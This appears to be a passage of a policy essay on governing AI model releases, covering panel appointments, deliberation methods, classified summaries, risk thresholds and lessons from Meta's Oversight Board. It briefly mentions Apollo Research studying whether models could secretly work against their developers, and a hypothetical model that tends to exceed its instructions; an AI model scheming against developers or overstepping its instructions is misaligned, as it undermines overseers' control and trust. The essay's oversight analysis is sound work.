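A federal agency for AI might be just as exposed. Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. He prefers how international accounting standards are set. Accountants' professional bodies founded a committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for 25 years. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry. Its members worked full-time,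 gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it.

This arrangement separates the people who pay the members from the people who can block their appointment, and neither group can dictate a standard. It would still produce a board of specialists. Auditors would then check each AI company against the board's standards. In accounting, the company being checked usually pays the auditor. To protect outside evaluators, Nguyen and colleagues suggest putting several years of funding and access to the models, including unreleased ones, into one agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

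Appointments to a release panel could also be divided among several bodies. A hospital association might nominate the defender and a lottery pick the citizens, while a legislative committee checked every name for conflicts of interest. Only that committee could remove a member, and only for cause, such as a hidden payment. If a panel of thirteen had two vacancies a year, a new government that filled all of them would not have named a majority until its fourth year. The drawback is that replacing most of a bad panel would take just as long.

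### Alternating analysis with deliberation

Independent members still depend on other people for facts. In the summer of 2025, the US health department told the American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies that their experts could no longer take part in the working groups that prepare evidence for the vaccine committee. The committee's new members therefore had fewer specialists to correct them.

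*Understanding Risk*, the National Research Council's 1996 report, describes the best-known method for briefing a mixed group, which it calls analytic-deliberative. Analysis means answering factual questions by methods that other specialists can check, and deliberation means discussing the questions together, including what matters and to whom. Many agencies had finished the analysis before they held a public meeting. The Council wanted the two to alternate, so that specialists might do more analysis after the group discussed the first results.

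The Council reasoned that an analysis can be correct and still answer the wrong question. It distinguished between getting the science right, which specialists can judge, and getting the right science, which depends on what the people affected need to know. The table applies the method to the hypothetical model that finds flaws in hospital software.

| Step | Who does it | What happens in the invented case |
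|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | The whole panel | The patients' representative asks when hospitals will be safe, which is later than when the software makers will have repaired the flaws |
| First analysis | Specialists | They survey hospitals and find that installing a repair takes 120 days, and that one hospital in ten has devices nobody can repair |
| Discuss the results | The whole panel | A citizen asks what will happen to those hospitals |
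| Second analysis | Specialists | They price the protection at $50,000 per hospital |
| Set the conditions | The whole panel | Members decide who should pay and when general access can begin |

Nonexperts don't do any of the technical work here, but they change what the specialists measure.

The method has no set end, since discussion can always raise another question. A company that wants to release could complain about delay, and an opponent could keep asking for studies. The Council answered that the effort should suit the decision, which is sensible but leaves open who decides when to stop. A release panel would need a limit, perhaps two rounds unless most members vote for a third. In a 2008 review, the Council concluded that public participation can improve both the quality and the legitimacy of a decision when the organisers do it well. Most of the review's evidence came from environmental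 disputes, where decisions may take years.

### Choosing witnesses and handling secrets

Michael Osterholm complained that the agency with a stake in the bird flu board's decision had picked the speakers. The US House of Representatives addresses a similar problem by letting the minority party demand at least one day with its own witnesses at committee hearings, which the majority controls. A release panel could let any three members call a witness and give them some money to find one. One of the three should be a specialist who knows the field's critics.

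Written briefings need the same protection. The developer could draft the description of the model, and a known critic could add comments in the margin before the members see it. Two opposing documents would be worse for nonexperts, who would have to work out where the documents disagree. Each briefing should also give the range of specialists' estimates, because a single figure would conceal disagreements that the panel may need to resolve.

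Jurors in American courts can decide espionage cases without security clearance. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge can replace a secret document with a summary or an agreed statement of facts, as long as the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. A panel could likewise consider a dangerous model from a summary that leaves out the steps of an attack but covers what an attacker could do with the model, how much skill and money that takes, who is likely to try, and how long defenders would need.

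Jurors are protected from a misleading summary of secret evidence because a judge and a defence lawyer with clearance have usually seen the original. A release panel would also need someone who has read the secret evidence and has no interest in the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for testing models, pairing an institution that can handle classified research, such as RAND, with a civil rights group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. A reader from the civil rights group would probably notice if a summary left out who would be hurt.

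Company secrets raise the same difficulty. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its models from the inside, and Mowshowitz quotes some of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

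Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. For a release panel, the most useful part of the agreements is the rule that evaluators may describe the effect of a redaction. Members who can't see the redacted evidence would at least know how much the conclusion depends on it.

### Setting thresholds before the model exists

A broad panel that hears witnesses and asks specialists for more analysis will take weeks at least, and developers may say they can't wait that long for each model. Setting the risk threshold in advance could save much of that time.

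The panel could meet once or twice a year to set a risk threshold for each kind of harm and each way of releasing a model. When a model is ready, specialists would estimate the probability of harm. They would approve the release if their highest estimate was below the threshold and refuse it if their lowest was above. If the estimates fell on both sides, the case would go to the full panel. With a threshold of 1%, estimates from 0.2% to 0.6% would lead to approval, while estimates from 0.4% to 3% would send the case to the panel.

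Parts of this arrangement are already in use, such as the AI companies' capability thresholds. Gadinis describes a Microsoft office that has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. It reasons from earlier cases and passes some decisions up to the chief executive. It once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. US ethics boards let one experienced member approve a low-risk study alone, but only the full board can reject one. That rule protects researchers from a hasty refusal. Hasty approval is the greater danger when a developer wants to publish an AI model's weights, so it should be easier for a few specialists to delay the release than to approve it.

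Suppose there are 20 releases a year, specialists need five days for each, and the full panel needs another 30. If every release went to the full panel, the wait would be 35 days. If specialists settled 16 and sent four back to the panel, the average wait would be 11 days. The objection about speed would then be fairly weak, since the US government already asks for 30 days with some models. But if specialists sent back 15 of the 20, the average would be 27.5 days and the arrangement would save little time.

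Specialists often can't estimate the probability of a catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so they would probably translate the panel's threshold into something they can measure, such as a score on a test. Whoever chooses the score decides how cautious to be, so nonexperts would need to approve the score as well as the threshold. A rule that recalls the full panel only when specialists disagree won't detect an error they all share. The panel's citizens and its defender should therefore be able to recall the full panel even when the specialists' estimates are unanimous.

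Even if each release meets the panel's risk threshold, the combined risk can also be higher than the panel intended. If 20 models a year each carried an independent 1% chance of serious harm, the chance of at least one such event would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. To keep that yearly chance at 5%, the panel would have to set the threshold for each release at about 0.26%. It would also have to decide whose models count, because a company with two releases a year would not want to share an allowance with one that has ten.

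The arrangement doesn't work for a danger that nobody discussed in advance. A panel might have set careful thresholds for pathogens and cyberattacks, and then receive a model that tends to exceed its instructions. Specialists should send such a model back to the panel rather than apply the nearest existing threshold, and the panel should expect the first model of each new kind to take the full 35 days.

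### Meta's Oversight Board

A company may still be free to ignore a panel's decision. The technology industry's longest experience of sharing decision-making power with a panel comes from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what Facebook, Instagram and Threads remove or leave up. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes its members as 20 experts from around the world with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds. The plan in its founding charter was for about 40 members. The members include law professors, journalists and former politicians, but nobody chosen at random from Meta's users.

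Users can appeal to the Oversight Board after they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can refer cases itself. A five-member panel considers each case, and a majority of the whole Board must approve its decision. The Board's ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). Meta must respond to the Board's recommendations on its general rules but does not have to adopt them.

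Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook's policies did not allow an indefinite one. The Board required the company to choose a proper penalty within six months, which left the hardest part of the decision to Facebook. The company set the suspension at two years.

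Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already given. Tolomia (2026) reports that Meta promised in 2024 to give at least $30 million a year for three years, and has now funded the Board through 2028 with an undisclosed sum. The trust protects members if they anger an executive this year, but protects them less if Meta changes its policy in 2028. Members who hope the Board will continue therefore have some reason to avoid antagonizing the company.

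Published accounts of the Board's influence are hard to compare. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two Board members (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), counts more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and says Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The Board's website lists 60% of more than 250 recommendations as "implemented or in progress". That figure may use a stricter measure, and the smaller total suggests it may also be older. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but some of those responses may be refusals. None of these figures separates small wording changes from large policy changes.

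Some of the Board's important recommendations have had little effect. After Brazil's 2022 election, it asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election safeguards worked. According to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors*, the Board complained in October 2026 that Meta still had not done so adequately. The Board has also struggled to get accurate information. During the Trump case, Facebook told it that a special system for reviewing prominent accounts affected only a small number of decisions. Leaked documents later showed that the system covered millions of users, and the Board said the company had not been fully forthcoming.

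The Oversight Board's worst setback came in January 2025, when Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others called on the members to resign together. Resigning would have embarrassed Meta, but users would have lost the one body that could overrule it on individual posts. The episode shows how little an adviser can do when the company doesn't ask for advice, since the Board's power over individual posts gave it no say in rules affecting billions of them.

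### What its members recommend to AI companies

In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos proposed that AI companies set up similar bodies, with stronger guarantees. Companies would fund these bodies irrevocably. Members would come from many parts of the world and serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. Each body would publish its decisions with reasons, and the company would have to respond publicly to the body's binding decisions and advice. The body would judge the company by standards the company could not change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

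They find Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust innovative but too secretive. They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's criticism that the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution gives users no rights and has no means of enforcement. *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, an article on the Board's site, adds that the document has no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims.

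Nossel returned to the subject in September in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), using her experience on the Board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. On October 1 the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the Board called for any oversight body to have a diverse membership, avoid working in isolation and be independent of the companies it oversees.

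The Board could benefit from this advice. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, its co-chairs had already urged every platform to accept independent oversight. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, which covered the Board's study of political speech in ten AI models, reported that the Board wanted to extend its work beyond Meta and that no other company had publicly shown interest. Yoshino and Lemos disclose that they are members and call the Board "far from perfect". Their proposals also go further than Meta has gone, so they are harder to dismiss as advertising.

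People with no stake in the Board want independent oversight too. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four other open letters from 2026, including one from 1,386 employees of AI companies and one from 84 academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mainly from outside rich countries. All four treat independent oversight as essential. Few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier, whose organisation helped lead the project behind the 84-signatory letter, sees this as a sign of poor coordination. The small overlap also suggests that each group would fill an oversight body with different people.

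Some of Yoshino and Lemos's recommendations would transfer easily to a release panel, especially fixed terms and secure funding. Their wish to let the body control its own membership is more doubtful, because members will tend to choose successors like themselves, and the panel could become narrow even without interference from the company. Human rights law is also a better guide to whether a company may delete a politician's post than to whether a 1% chance of a serious cyberattack is acceptable.

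The greatest difference is timing. The Oversight Board usually reviews a decision after Meta has made it, and Meta can restore a post it was wrong to remove. A ruling made after a developer has published a model's weights could not undo the release. Yoshino and Lemos want a clear line between binding decisions and advice but don't say which a ruling on release would be. If AI companies drew the line where Meta does, their boards might be able to overrule a chatbot's refusal to answer one user but only advise on whether to release the chatbot.

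### Between advice and a veto

A panel can also be given the power to delay a release but not to stop it. The British House of Lords can delay most laws by about a year but can't stop them if the elected House of Commons insists. A release panel could similarly delay a release by 60 days, after which the company could go ahead if it had published its reasons. The delay would give hospitals time to prepare and critics time to object, and it would do much less harm than a permanent veto if the panel was wrong. It would be too weak for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because the danger would be the same after 60 days. The panel's refusal should be binding when a company wants to publish a model's weights.

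The voting rule also matters. Letting any one member veto a release can block many safe releases, and it is no safer than majority rule when all members share the same error. A delay is less drastic than a refusal, so it could require fewer votes. On the panel of seven, any two of the six voting members might be able to impose a delay, while a permanent refusal would need four.

Publishing a panel's reasons would make all these powers more useful, because other developers could learn what a panel is likely to refuse and later panels could follow or reject the earlier reasoning. The Oversight Board publishes dissenting members' views without naming them. Anonymity would protect an evaluator who may later need work from the company being evaluated, but it would also make conflicts of interest harder to spot.

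A panel should at least publish its members' estimates of the probability of harm separately from the thresholds they applied, so that readers can tell whether members disagree about facts or values. The six members of the US biosecurity board who opposed publishing Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper disagreed with the majority about what the virus could do, so more evidence might have settled the matter. If they had instead accepted the majority's estimate but refused the risk, more ferret experiments would not have settled it.
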